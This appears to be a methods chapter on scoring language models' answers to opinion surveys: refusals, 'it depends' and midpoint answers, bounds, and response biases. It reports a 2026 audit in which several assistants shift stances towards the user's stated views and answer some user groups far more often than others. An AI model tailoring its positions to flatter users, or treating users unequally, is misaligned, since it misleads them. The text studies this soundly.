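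Both methods, like worst-case bounds, assume that there is an answer to recover. Kroh (2004), in *Taking "Don't Knows" as Valid Responses*, objects that some questions do not apply to some respondents, so imputation replaces a valid "don't know" with an estimate of what the person would say in a situation they are not in. The same may be true of a model that refuses, since it is unclear whether it has an opinion to withhold. Also, when a model refuses an item every time, neither method has any answers to that item to estimate from.

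### Six AI systems and 7,500 conversations

Timoneda (2026) found in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that recent AI systems refuse often enough for the scoring rule to determine the result. The study tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 7,500 conversations about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a question with nothing at stake, whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

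In most conversations, a scripted user first revealed a view on the topic over seven messages. On abortion, the user had one of five identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer, whatever the system had said. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and identity, including a condition in which the user revealed nothing. Each conversation produced three answers, for a total of 22,500.

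Two of the tested models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, served as judges and labelled every answer. They checked whether the system presented a view as its own. "I think both sides have real merit" counts as a position, which the judges would normally score near the middle of the scale, while a list of each side's arguments without any endorsement counts as a refusal. A third label covered answers that state one side as plain fact, which were common on climate change, and the judges scored these as positions too. The judges agreed on the label for 93.9% of the answers, and Timoneda left out the rest.

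The study counts answers that present both sides as refusals, so its refusal rates are far higher than if it counted only explicit declines. On abortion, GPT refused 7% of the time and the other five systems refused between 76% and 100% of the time, with Gemma refusing all 900 times.

The main measure is a slope. Timoneda numbered the identities from −2 (strongly conservative) to +2 (strongly liberal) and estimated how far a system's stance moved towards the user's side with each step. On the abortion scale, 0 stands for a complete ban and 10 for no restrictions at all, so a slope of 1 means that the answers to the two most extreme users differ by about four points. The main analysis omits refusals, and an appendix repeats it with every refusal scored at 5. These are the results for abortion:

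| System | Refusal rate | Slope, refusals omitted | Slope, refusals scored at 5 | Worst-case bounds on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.32 to 1.08 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 | −2.04 to 2.76 |
| Mistral | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 | −2.17 to 2.57 |
| Grok | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 | −2.27 to 2.56 |
| Claude | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.55 to 2.59 |
| Gemma | 100% | None | None | −3.00 to 3.00 |

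The experiment compares how a system treats users with different identities. It shows how strongly an estimate depends on how refusals are scored when refusals are common. It includes no human survey groups, so it cannot show whether a system's answers resemble those of, say, Democrats or Republicans.

### Why midpoint scoring flattens some slopes and steepens others

The formula for midpoint scoring explains the changes if it is applied to each identity separately. For users with identity $g$, the average with refusals scored at the midpoint is

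$$c+r_g(m_g-c)$$

Here $r_g$ is the share of answers to those users that take a position, and $m_g$ is the mean of those positions. Midpoint scoring therefore mixes the positions the system takes with how often it takes one.

If a system answers all users equally often, scoring refusals at the midpoint multiplies the slope by the share of questions answered. DeepSeek's positions on abortion averaged about 0.1 for strongly conservative users and roughly 8 for strongly liberal ones, but it took a position in only 16% of its answers to the conservatives and 26% of those to the liberals. Scoring the rest at 5 moves the averages to about 4.2 and 5.8 and shrinks the gap between them from about eight points to less than two. Over all five identities, the slope falls from 1.53 to 0.36. Claude answered even less often, and its slope falls from 0.30 to 0.02.

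If a system refuses some users more than others, scoring refusals at the midpoint can create a slope. On climate change, the scale runs from 0 (denial) to 10 (the scientific consensus). When Gemma took a position, it averaged 9.47 for strongly sceptical users and 10 for users who strongly accepted the evidence. But it took a position in only a little over half of its answers to the sceptical users, compared with nearly all of its answers to the others. Scoring the refusals at 5 lowers the average for the sceptical users to about 7.5 and leaves the average for the accepting users near 10. The slope rises from 0.20 to 0.69, even though Gemma's answers are the same.

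Both effects can occur together. Mistral's positions on abortion were on the liberal side for every identity, and it answered 31% of the time for strongly liberal users and 9% for strongly conservative ones. Multiplying its slope of 0.43 by its overall answered share would give about 0.09. The slope with refusals scored at 5 is actually 0.20, because Mistral answered liberals more often, which raises their average further above 5.

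Grok's results on Catalan independence show that two scoring rules can agree by accident, so their agreement doesn't establish that a result is robust. Its slope was 0.46 with refusals omitted and 0.47 with refusals scored at 5. When Grok took a position, it opposed independence for users of every identity, and it answered strongly unionist users 56% of the time and strongly pro-independence users 5% of the time. The slope with refusals omitted describes movement within the unionist half of the scale, while the slope with refusals scored at 5 mostly reflects which users received an answer.

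Omitting refusals also distorts the average when an analyst pools all users. Claude took a position on abortion in 65 answers to users who had revealed a view, and 48 of those answers went to strongly conservative users, who made up a fifth of these conversations. A plain average of the 65 would mostly reflect how Claude answers strongly conservative users. An analyst could apply the missing-at-random correction, which averages the answers for each identity and then weights the identities equally. This works only if the few answers to the other users are typical of what Claude would have told them if it had taken a position every time.

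Midpoint scoring can also hide a change between versions of a system. Timoneda had tested Grok 3 with the same abortion script in February 2026. With refusals scored at 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. But among answers that took a position, the average for strongly liberal users fell from 9.24 to 4.41. More than two thirds of the answers to these users were refusals in both versions, so the added 5s hid most of the change.

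### How much the bounds can establish

The worst-case bounds on a slope come from placing every refusal at whichever end of the scale lowers the slope most, and then at whichever end raises it most. Gemma's bounds of −3 and 3 on abortion are simply the flattest and steepest slopes that the scale allows. A slope of 3 results when all conservative users receive a 0 and all liberal users a 10:

$$\frac{(-2)(0)+(-1)(0)+(1)(10)+(2)(10)}{(-2)^2+(-1)^2+0^2+1^2+2^2}=\frac{30}{10}=3$$

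On abortion, only GPT's slope stays above zero whatever answers it would have given in place of its refusals. DeepSeek's slope on Catalan independence also stays above zero, with bounds of 0.69 and 2.44, because DeepSeek refused only 35% of the time on that topic. For models that refused often, the bounds range from strong movement away from the user to strong movement towards the user. The bounds are therefore a useful check on results that look precise but are based on very few answers. Claude's slope on Catalan independence was 0.51 and statistically significant at the 5% level, but it was based on ten answers, and its bounds were −2.94 and 2.96.

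Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed narrower bounds for a similar problem in a randomised experiment on Job Corps, a US job-training programme. Researchers can observe wages only for people with jobs, and the training may affect who has a job. If it helps some people into work, comparing the wages of employed people in the two groups means comparing different kinds of people. Lee's method trims the surplus from the group with more observed outcomes. It does not require a variable that affects only whether an outcome is observed, as typical selection models do, or a scale with fixed ends, as worst-case bounds do.

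The method does need one assumption, which *Trimming for Bounds on Treatment Effects with Missing Outcomes* describes as a monotonicity restriction. The treatment may bring people into the observed group or take people out of it, but it may not do both. Timoneda applied the method to the difference between the two most extreme identities, with user identity as the treatment. For Claude on abortion it works as follows:

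1. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 5% of its answers to strongly liberal ones.
2. Assume that Claude would also have answered a conservative user in every case where it answered a liberal one. Of the 35%, then, 5 percentage points are cases that Claude would have answered for either user, and 30 points are cases that it answered only because the user was conservative.
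3. The surplus is (0.35 − 0.05)/0.35, or 86% of the answers to conservatives. Of the 48 answers, about seven remain.
4. Nobody knows which seven belong in the comparison, so the analyst tries both extremes. If they are the answers most opposed to legal abortion, Claude's stance is 4.57 points more liberal with liberal users than with conservative ones. If they are the answers most in favour, it is 0.43 points less liberal.

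The range from −0.43 to 4.57 is much narrower than the worst-case range for the same difference, −7.95 to 8.13, but it still includes zero. So the data do not establish that Claude moves its stance towards the user, even though the slope of 0.30 was statistically significant. They do show that Claude answers strongly conservative users about seven times as often as strongly liberal ones, a difference that reporting refusal as a separate outcome captures directly.

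For DeepSeek, the two answered shares, 26% and 16%, are closer together, and trimming removes 40% of the answers to liberals. The same method gives narrow bounds of 7.77 and 8.39, against a worst-case range of −6.26 to 9.51. DeepSeek's stance therefore moves by about eight points on a ten-point scale among the conversations it would have answered for either user.

That conclusion depends on the monotonicity assumption, which the answered shares cannot prove. DeepSeek answers liberals more often overall, but in some cases it might still have answered a conservative and refused a liberal. A model's replies vary from run to run, so nobody can observe how the same conversation would have gone with another identity. The bounds also apply only to conversations that the system would have answered whichever identity the user had. For Claude, these are about 5% of the total, and the method does not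 estimate what Claude would have told the other users.

### Evidence about what refusals leave out

The system's earlier replies give some clues about the missing answers. Before the direct question, the user made four statements about abortion, and the judges also scored the replies to these. DeepSeek's replies to the last statement averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. It then refused about three quarters of the direct questions. Scoring each refusal as 5 would treat DeepSeek as neutral just after its replies had leaned towards the user's views.

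On Catalan independence, DeepSeek took a position in 19% of its first answers, 95% of its answers after a follow-up message pressed it for one, and 97% after a second. Over all three turns, its mean position ranged from 1.74 for strongly unionist users to 9.81 for strongly pro-independence users. An analyst who had stopped after the first question and scored the refusals at 5 would have recorded a largely neutral system. The forced-choice experiments by Röttger and colleagues showed that answers given under pressure can differ from those a system gives freely. Still, DeepSeek's later answers are evidence against scoring its refusals on this topic at 5.

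### Whether a refusal belongs at the midpoint

There is a reasonable argument for scoring refusals at the midpoint if the aim is to measure how a text appears to its reader. Someone who asks whether abortion should be legal and receives a balanced account of both sides may well conclude that the system is in the middle. Omitting the reply would discard that apparent position. Timoneda also notes that developers score such replies at the midpoint in their own evaluations.

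A test against human coding partly supports this. Before the main study, Timoneda had scored 700 pilot answers on abortion by hand, on the same scale from 0 to 10. The model judges later excluded 555 of them, nearly all as refusals and 28 because the judges disagreed. Timoneda had scored 347 of these 555 as 5, 203 as 6 and five as 7, an average of 5.4. Scoring them all as 5 would have been close on average, but it would have removed the slight lean towards legal abortion that Timoneda saw in more than a third of them.

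The test is limited because the answers came from one earlier GPT release that never argued for restricting abortion, and the study's author was the only coder. A coder who has to score a balanced text from 0 to 10 also has little choice but to put it near the middle. The scores show how the text reads but don't show what the system would have said if it had taken a position.

Timoneda responds to midpoint scoring by arguing that declining to judge between two sides is different from holding a moderate view. Under the scoring instructions, a 5 on the abortion scale means a compromise in which abortion is legal with meaningful limits, such as a time limit. A system that lists the arguments on each side has not endorsed such limits. A 5 on the climate scale means presenting acceptance and scepticism of the science as equally credible. Gemma did not necessarily do that when it declined to answer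 a sceptic, and its other answers on the topic scored close to 10.

A 5 can also mean that a judge could not interpret the answer. When users pressed the systems on whether people should have free access to guns, some replied with just "Yes" or "No", and the judges saw only the answer, without the conversation. GPT-5.5 scored "Yes" at 0 and nearly every "No" at 6, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored both at 5. The slope relating Grok's gun-control answers to the user's views on abortion was 0.43 using GPT-5.5's scores and 0.11 using Claude Opus 4.8's.

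When models are compared with human groups, consistency seems to require scoring refusals by the same rule for both, but that rule will affect them very differently. Midpoint scoring moves the average score of a human group with 1.5% nonresponse 1.5% of the way towards the middle of the scale, and that of a model that refuses 76% of the time 76% of the way.

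## "It depends", "neither" and midpoint answers

Analysts sometimes choose to score a refusal at the midpoint, but many other replies fall there because the model picks "Neither agree nor disagree" or writes "It depends". These replies can be harder to score than they look, even though the questionnaire often gives them a number already. That number is right only if the reply expresses a moderate opinion, and research on human surveys suggests that many middle answers do not.

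### Four meanings of a middle answer

Take the statement "The government should cap rents", with five options from "Strongly agree" (1) to "Strongly disagree" (5). Four people could all choose "Neither agree nor disagree" (3) for different reasons:

| Meaning | How the person might explain the answer | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate view | "A loose cap that lets rents rise with wages is about right." | 3 |
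| Conditional view | "Yes where housing is short, no elsewhere." | 1 or 2 in some places, 4 or 5 in others |
| No opinion | "I've never thought about it." | None |
| Avoidance | "I'd rather not get into that." | Unknown |

A score of 3 accurately describes only the person with the moderate view. For the person with the conditional view, 3 is at best an average of two answers, and they would probably have clearly agreed or disagreed if asked about one particular city. The person with no opinion has no position to record. The person who avoids the question may have a strong opinion, so a 3 creates the same problem as scoring a refusal at the midpoint.

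The wording of a model's free-text answer often shows which of the four meanings applies, but the meanings can't be told apart when the model returns only a letter or a number.

### What people mean when they choose the middle

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) analyzed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews, although overall opinion hardly changed. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected from coin tosses. Converse concluded that a minority had stable opinions and that many others answered more or less at random. He later called these answers "non-attitudes".

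Such a figure requires few people to have stable opinions. If 30% of people always take the same side and the other 70% toss a coin each time, the share on the same side twice is 0.30 + 0.70/2, or 65% (13 in 20). Unstable answers alone don't show how many people have no opinion. Christopher Achen objected in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions also produce unstable answers, even from people who have real opinions.

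For *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave random parts of a sample different versions of the same question. Offering a middle option, instead of waiting for people to volunteer it, typically raised its share by 10 to 20 percentage points. The extra middle answers came from both sides roughly in proportion, so the balance between supporters and opponents changed little. Offering "don't know" also drew many people away from substantive answers.

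In *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (2014), Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Patten Smith asked people who had chosen "neither agree nor disagree" whether they had a neutral opinion or no opinion. The great majority said they had no opinion. The researchers call these answers "face-saving don't knows", because "neither" lets people avoid admitting that they don't know. Moving these answers to the "don't know" category changed both the descriptive results and the estimated relationships between variables. Pew found a similar pattern in an experiment with a question about Narendra Modi, where the option of saying they had never heard of him drew people almost entirely from the two mild answers.

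The same ambiguity affects a person's average over many items. Someone who averages in the middle may hold moderate views, combine strong left-wing and strong right-wing views, or have answered carelessly. *Moderates* (Anthony Fowler and colleagues, 2023) introduces a statistical model that uses the pattern of answers to separate these cases. It estimates the probability that a respondent belongs to each of three types: people whose answers fit a position on one left-right dimension, people with real views that do not fit it, and people who pay no attention to the questions.

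The pattern of answers across questions can help distinguish moderates from people who answer at random. On rents, a consistent moderate would support a loose cap and oppose both a total freeze and a ban on all caps. Someone who answered at random would support the freeze and the ban about half the time. Fowler and colleagues found that most Americans fit the left-right dimension and that many of them are genuinely near its centre. So it would be equally wrong to treat every middle score as a non-attitude or every one as a moderate view.

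Some of these checks are easy to run on a language model. An analyst can state the condition ("in a city where few homes are empty"), add proposals on both sides of the compromise, and repeat the item with the options reversed. Replies to the follow-up question that Sturgis and colleagues used are harder to interpret, because a model's explanation of its answer may have little to do with how it produced the answer.

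### OpinionQA's hedge rule on one item

When a hedge is the last option in the list, OpinionQA gives it the mean value of the other options. Suppose a survey asks whether a change is good or bad for the country. Among the public, 40% answer "Good", 40% "Bad" and 20% "Neither", while a model always answers "Neither".

With "Good" at 1, "Bad" at 2 and "Neither" at 1.5, the 40% at each end must move half a step to match the model. The Wasserstein distance is

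$$0.4\times0.5+0.4\times0.5=0.4$$

An analyst who simply numbered the options in the order listed would put "Neither" at 3. The people who said "Good" would then have to move two steps and those who said "Bad" one step:

$$0.4\times2+0.4\times1=1.2$$

The placement also changes which constant answer is closest to the public:

| The model always answers | Distance with "Neither" at 1.5 | Distance with "Neither" at 3 |
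|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| "Bad" | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| "Neither" | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Placing "Neither" at 3 is hard to defend. It puts "Neither" further from "Good" than "Bad" is, and it makes "Bad" look closer to an evenly divided public than "Good" does, only because "Bad" comes second in the list. The OpinionQA rule avoids both problems, but it makes "Neither" the closest answer to a public in which four out of five people chose "Good" or "Bad".

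The alignment score depends on one more choice. Its formula divides the distance by $N-1$, and Santurkar and colleagues define $N$ as the number of options excluding refusal, which is 3 here, so the divisor is 2. They also describe $N-1$ as the largest possible distance, but with the options at 1, 1.5 and 2 that distance is only 1. The two descriptions give different scores:

| Position of "Neither" | Divisor | Score of a model that always answers "Neither" | Lowest possible score on the item |
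|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 (hedge counted in $N$) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1 (largest possible distance) | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 |

If the divisor is 2, a model that always answers "Good" scores 0.50 even when everyone in the public answers "Bad". Items with a hedge would then raise a model's average alignment whatever it answered, and would have less effect on comparisons between groups. Anyone who reuses the score should check which divisor their code uses.

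The rule has a further consequence for a model that always hedges. Let $h$ be the share of a group that answers "Neither". Everyone else is half a step away, whichever side they took, so the distance is

$$W=\frac{1-h}{2}$$

The formula depends only on $h$, so a group with 70% "Good", 10% "Bad" and 20% "Neither" is as far from the model as a group with 10% "Good", 70% "Bad" and the same 20% "Neither". If the second group had 25% "Neither", the model would seem closer to it than to the first, although the model's answers contain no information about whether the change is good or bad.

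The rule also assigns midpoint scores to answers with different meanings. One OpinionQA item asks whether technology companies have too much power, not enough or "About the right amount". The last answer is a definite view, and the mean of the other two options is a sensible score for it. Another item asks whether private citizens should be allowed to fly drones near crime scenes, with "It depends" as the third option. That answer is conditional, but its midpoint score represents a mixture of "allowed" and "not allowed".

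A third item runs from "Always acceptable" (1) to "Never acceptable" (4) and ends with "Not sure". If "Not sure" counts as a hedge, its score is 2.5, between "Sometimes acceptable" and "Rarely acceptable". If it counts as an ordinary fifth option, its score is 5, one point past "Never acceptable". The paper's examples of hedges, "Neither" and "About the same", don't settle which score applies. A person who is not sure has no known position on the scale, so leaving the answer out, as OpinionQA does with refusals, would be better than either score.

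### Neutral and skipped statements in voting-advice tools

Voting-advice tools compare a user's answers with those of political parties, and they need a rule for scoring middle answers. The best-known German one is the Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education. Users can agree with a statement, disagree, choose "neutral" or skip it, and the parties have answered the same statements in advance. A user and a party get two points for the same answer, one point if exactly one of them is neutral, and none if they take opposite sides. The tool divides the total by the highest possible score, leaving skipped statements out of both.

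If "disagree" is 0, "neutral" is 1 and "agree" is 2, the points for one statement are 2 minus the distance between the model's answer and the party's. A neutral answer gets at least 1 point with every party, and 2 with a party that is also neutral. OpinionQA's rule for a hedge between two options works the same way if the divisor is the largest possible distance.

Someone who gives such a test to a model has to decide whether to record "It depends" as "neutral" or "skip". Suppose a model takes a side on four of ten statements and hedges on the other six. Party X shares all four positions, Party Y shares one, and both take a side on every statement. Party Z shares two, opposes the other two and is neutral on the six statements where the model hedges.

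| Party | Match if hedges count as skipped | Match if hedges count as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| X | 8/8 = 100% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Y | 2/8 = 25% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Z | 4/8 = 50% | 16/20 = 80% |

Counting hedges as neutral pulls X and Y towards 50%, because each gets half the points on six statements. Their order stays the same, but Z becomes the best match because it was neutral on the same statements as the model, even though it opposes half of the positions the model actually took.

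A human user with a view between the two sides can choose "neutral", and one without a view can skip the question. A model's answer of "It depends" could mean either, so the analyst should report results with it coded both ways, as neutral and as a skip, unless the text shows which one applies.

### Nine models and five changes to survey questions

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues gave nine language models the kind of paired questions that Schuman and Presser had used with people. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't describe current ones, but few studies have tested so many changes to the answer options together.

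The researchers took opinion items from OpinionQA and wrote an altered version of each. They used five changes that shift people's answers in a known direction:

| Change to the question | Pairs | Expected effect in people |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence: reword a two-option question to suggest the first option, as in "Wouldn't you agree that…?" | 176 | The suggested answer gains |
| Allow/forbid: ask whether to forbid something instead of whether to allow it | 40 | Fewer people "forbid" than "do not allow" |
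| Response order: reverse the options | 271 | Options at the top of a written list gain |
| Opinion floating: add "Don't know" to a scale with a midpoint | 126 | The midpoint loses |
| Odd/even scale: compare the scale with and without a midpoint | 126 | Without a midpoint, the mild options gain |

The other 1,839 of the 2,578 pairs tested edits that people normally ignore when reading, such as typing errors and letters scrambled inside words. If these edits also changed a model's answers, its reaction to a new answer option would be weaker evidence of a human-like bias.

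Each model answered every question 50 times with a letter. The researchers repeated the prompt whenever the reply was not a valid letter, so the data contain no refusals. They tried GPT-4 but left it out because it rarely gave a valid answer. For each model and each type of change, they averaged the shift over all pairs and tested whether the average differed from zero.

The table gives those averages, which appear to be in percentage points, since one is larger than the 50 replies collected per question. A positive number is a shift in the human direction, and "ns" marks a shift that was not significant at the 5% level.

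| Model | Acquiescence | Allow/forbid | Response order | "Don't know" added | Midpoint removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.9 | −60.4 | 24.9 | 4.3 | 1.1 (ns) |
| Llama 2 13B | −11.9 | −55.1 | 45.8 | 4.1 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.3 | −42.2 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.1 (ns) | −7.1 (ns) | −9.8 | −1.3 (ns) | 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 1.9 (ns) | −7.3 (ns) | −9.3 | −0.2 (ns) | 21.3 |
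| Llama 2 70B Chat | 11.1 | 4.0 (ns) | −0.5 (ns) | 1.6 | 26.5 |
| Solar | 18.5 | 6.8 (ns) | −9.7 | 1.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 25.3 | −2.7 (ns) | −11.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 6.5 | 8.6 (ns) | −11.1 | 0.1 (ns) | 2.0 (ns) |

The first three models are base models. The Chat models were further trained on instructions and human ratings, and Solar is a version of Llama 2 70B trained to follow instructions. The published formula for the response-order column subtracts the count for the first option in the original question from the count for the last option in the reversed one, and a positive result does not obviously mean a preference for the top of the list.

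Adding a "Don't know" option reduced midpoint answers in five of the nine models, as it does in people, but by no more than 4.3 points. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, midpoint answers rose by 11.9 points, though one would expect them to fall if the model had been using "neither" to mean "don't know".

Even the small human-like shifts may not mean much, because random choice would produce a similar shift. A model choosing at random among five options would pick the midpoint 20% of the time, and adding "Don't know" as a sixth option would lower that to 16.7%. That is a drop of 3.3 points, and the three base models dropped by 2.4 to 4.3 points.

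The last column can also be compared with random choice. Random answers fall on the two mild options 40% of the time when there are five options and 50% when there are four, so random choice alone produces a gain of 10 points when the midpoint is removed. Llama 2 70B's gain of 12.2 points is only slightly larger. The gains of 17.5 to 26.5 points in Solar, the Chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo are well above 10 and suggest that these models often chose the midpoint when they had one and moved to a mild option when they didn't, as people do.

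Random choice cannot explain a shift in the acquiescence column, because both versions of the question have two options. Six models gave the suggested answer significantly more often under the leading wording, one gave it less often and two hardly changed. In Llama 2 70B, its Chat version and Solar, typing errors and scrambled letters caused no significant change on the same questions, which makes the effect of the leading wording more convincing. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, one kind of scrambling moved answers 28.7 points away from the first option, about five times as far as the leading wording moved them towards it.

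Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that the models generally did not show human-like response biases. No model matched the human pattern on all five changes, and every model's answers shifted significantly with at least some of the spelling changes. Where the answers of both a base model and its Chat version shifted, the Chat version's shift was usually larger, and it was 81% larger on average.

People with firm opinions are less affected by changes in wording. To test for this in models, the researchers measured how widely each model's 50 answers were spread over the options. In seven of the nine models, they found no link between a wider spread and a larger shift in answers. The two GPT-3.5 models scored nearly the same on OpinionQA's measure of similarity to the US public, but a "Don't know" option raised midpoint use by 11.9 points in one and hardly changed it in the other. A good match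 with the public's answers therefore does not show that a model uses the middle option as people do.

### What remained after shuffling the answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, examined whether models were answering at random. They tested 43 models, from GPT-2 with 110 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and also GPT-4. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, and compared the models' answers with data from about 3.2 million people.

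Following OpinionQA, the researchers read the probability that the models assigned to each answer letter. They measured how evenly a distribution was spread with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has an equal share. In the census data, entropy varied a great deal between questions. For instance, people are split almost evenly by sex, while most have not given birth in the past year. For any one base model, entropy hardly varied between questions.

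The reason was a preference for certain letters, above all "A". The paper illustrates the correction with a question about whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. A model gives "A" a probability of 0.82 and "B" 0.11 when "A" stands for "Yes". When the researchers swap the answers so that "A" stands for "No", it gives "A" 0.80 and "B" 0.15. The calculation then has three steps:

1. In the first order, the share for "Yes" is 0.82/(0.82 + 0.11), or 88%.
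2. In the second order, it is 0.15/(0.80 + 0.15), or 16%.
3. The average of the two is 52%.

Judged by the first prompt alone, the model looks fairly certain that the person gave birth. Judged by the second alone, it looks fairly certain that she did not. The average shows that it was mostly choosing "A". For questions with more options, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all possible orders, or over a large sample of them. This removes the effect of position and lettering, leaving the model's response to the content of the options.

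The base models' corrected answers were close to evenly spread on every question, regardless of model size. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still usually more evenly spread than the census data. On average, every model's answers were closer to a uniform distribution than to the answers of the US population or of any state's population. A GPT-4 model matched the human data best, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

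These questions ask about the sex or health insurance of "this person" without describing anyone, so an even spread of answers may be a reasonable way for a model to express ignorance. But the researchers also tested a selection of models on opinion surveys, including the Pew surveys in OpinionQA. They found that the models' alignment with a group rose with the entropy of the group's answers, so the models looked most similar to whichever groups were most evenly divided.

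This offers a different explanation for a result in OpinionQA, where Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were most aligned with people who were moderate, on low incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups have the most evenly spread answers within ideology, income and religion. People over 65 and widowed people, whom OpinionQA's models represented poorly, have the least evenly spread answers within age and marital status. A base model could therefore match moderates best even if its answers did not reflect moderate views.

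The explanation fits some models less well than others. Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models departed from the pattern before the correction but resembled the others after it. All these models are at least two years old, and entropy fell after instruction training, so the near-uniform result may not hold for today's chat models. The shuffling test is still easy to apply to them.

### Why random answers average to the middle

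Suppose the options run from 1 to $N$ and a model picks each of them equally often. Its average is

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+N}{N}=\frac{N+1}{2}$$

which is the midpoint of the scale. On a five-point scale, that average is 3. A model that always answers "Neither" also averages 3, and so does one that answers "Strongly agree" half the time and "Strongly disagree" the other half.

Comparing the full distributions distinguishes these models. When the human group is split evenly between the two end points, alignment is 0.5 for the model that always chooses the midpoint, 0.8 for the random model and 1 for the evenly divided model.

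Partly random answers have a milder effect. If a share $s$ of the answers depends on the content of the item and averages $m$, while the rest are random, the overall average is

$$sm+(1-s)c$$

where $c$ is the midpoint. This is the formula for scoring refusals at the midpoint, with random answers in place of refusals. A model whose meaningful answers average 1.5 on a five-point scale, but which answers at random 60% of the time, averages 2.4 and looks mildly favourable when its meaningful answers are strongly so.

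Averaging many items can make a model that answers at random look as if it holds a stable, moderate view. One random answer on a five-point scale has a standard deviation of about 1.41, but the average of 20 independent answers has a standard deviation of 1.41/√20, or about 0.32. Repeated questionnaires would therefore keep placing the model close to 3, the midpoint. Reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates the opposite position, don't expose the problem, because a random answer is still random after the analyst reverses its score.

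Random answers can also earn high alignment scores. On the free-tuition item from Pew's 2021 survey, a model that always chose "Somewhat favor", the answer nearest to the public's average, would score 0.70 against the public. A model that gave each of the four options a 25% probability would score 0.91, because the public's answers are also spread fairly evenly.

Something similar may have happened in OpinionQA. Of the nine models, ada aligned most closely with each of the five ideological groups, scoring from 0.791 for very liberal people to 0.822 for moderates. It was also the smallest, with 350 million parameters. Text-davinci-003, a much more capable model, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option and scored between 0.661 and 0.721. The formula penalises putting so much probability on one option, so ada's higher score does not show that it captured public opinion better.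 Studies can guard against this misreading by reporting the score that uniform answers would get on the same items and comparing every model with it.

### Midpoint and neutral answers in current models

Models differ widely in how often they choose neutral options. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 paper on stated and revealed preferences (not the study of Asian public opinion with the same short title), gave 24 models a choice between two values and added "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as options. When asked directly which value they preferred, the models chose a neutral option in 48.2% to 100% of cases. When preferences were inferred from choices in concrete scenarios, two generations of Llama models mostly picked a side, while some Mistral models were neutral in nearly every scenario.

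The paper excludes neutral answers before ranking the values because they would create too many ties. That is reasonable for a ranking, but the ranking then describes only the cases in which a model took a side. If a model was neutral every time, no answers remain from which to rank its values. A forced choice between the two values would have produced a complete ranking for the same model and hidden its neutrality, which is the reason to doubt that ranking.

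In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a "Skip" option to yes-or-no questions and "Prefer not to answer" to choices between two alternatives. Models used the new options, but the measured bias rarely changed by more than 5 percentage points, increasing on some datasets and decreasing on others. This resembles Schuman and Presser's finding that many people choose a middle option when it is offered, but the balance between the sides changes little. How often a model abstained also did not reliably indicate how biased it was. A separate test is needed to see whether these results hold for political opinions, where models may hedge more on some topics than on others.

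Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and asked them to predict each person's answers to 68 rating-scale items. They tested 47 models that write their answers and 14 "decision models", a new type that returns only a probability for each point on the scale. The study therefore concerns simulated respondents, not what a model says when asked for its own view.

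Decision models cannot refuse or write "It depends", but the analyst still has to turn their probabilities into an answer, and that step can create midpoints. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared three ways of doing it: rounding the average, taking the most probable option, and drawing an option at random according to the probabilities. Suppose a model assigns 40% to option 1, 5% each to options 2, 3 and 4, and 45% to option 5. The average is

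$$0.40\times1+0.05\times(2+3+4)+0.45\times5=3.1$$

and rounds to 3, although the model gave that option a probability of only 5%. The most probable option is 5, and a random draw would give 1 or 5 in 85% of cases.

The study rounded by default because a rounded score comes closest to a single written answer. But the original probabilities, averaged over respondents, matched the distribution of the employees' answers much better than the rounded scores did. Rounding may therefore explain part of a high rate of midpoint answers from a decision model. An analyst can check this by comparing that rate with the probability the model assigned to the midpoint.

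## Acquiescence, or agreeing whatever the statement says

A model can also end up at the midpoint by agreeing with everything. Suppose it answers "Strongly agree" to all ten statements in a questionnaire about rent control. If every statement favours rent control, the model gets the most favourable score possible. If five favour it and five oppose it, the same answers average to the middle of the scale. Neither score reflects a view on rent control, because the model agrees whatever the statement says.

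### Telling acquiescence from similar habits

Acquiescence is attraction to whatever position a statement puts forward. Three other habits can produce the same "Yes" or "Agree", and each needs its own test:

| Habit | What attracts the answer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | The position in the statement | State the opposite position: the model agrees again |
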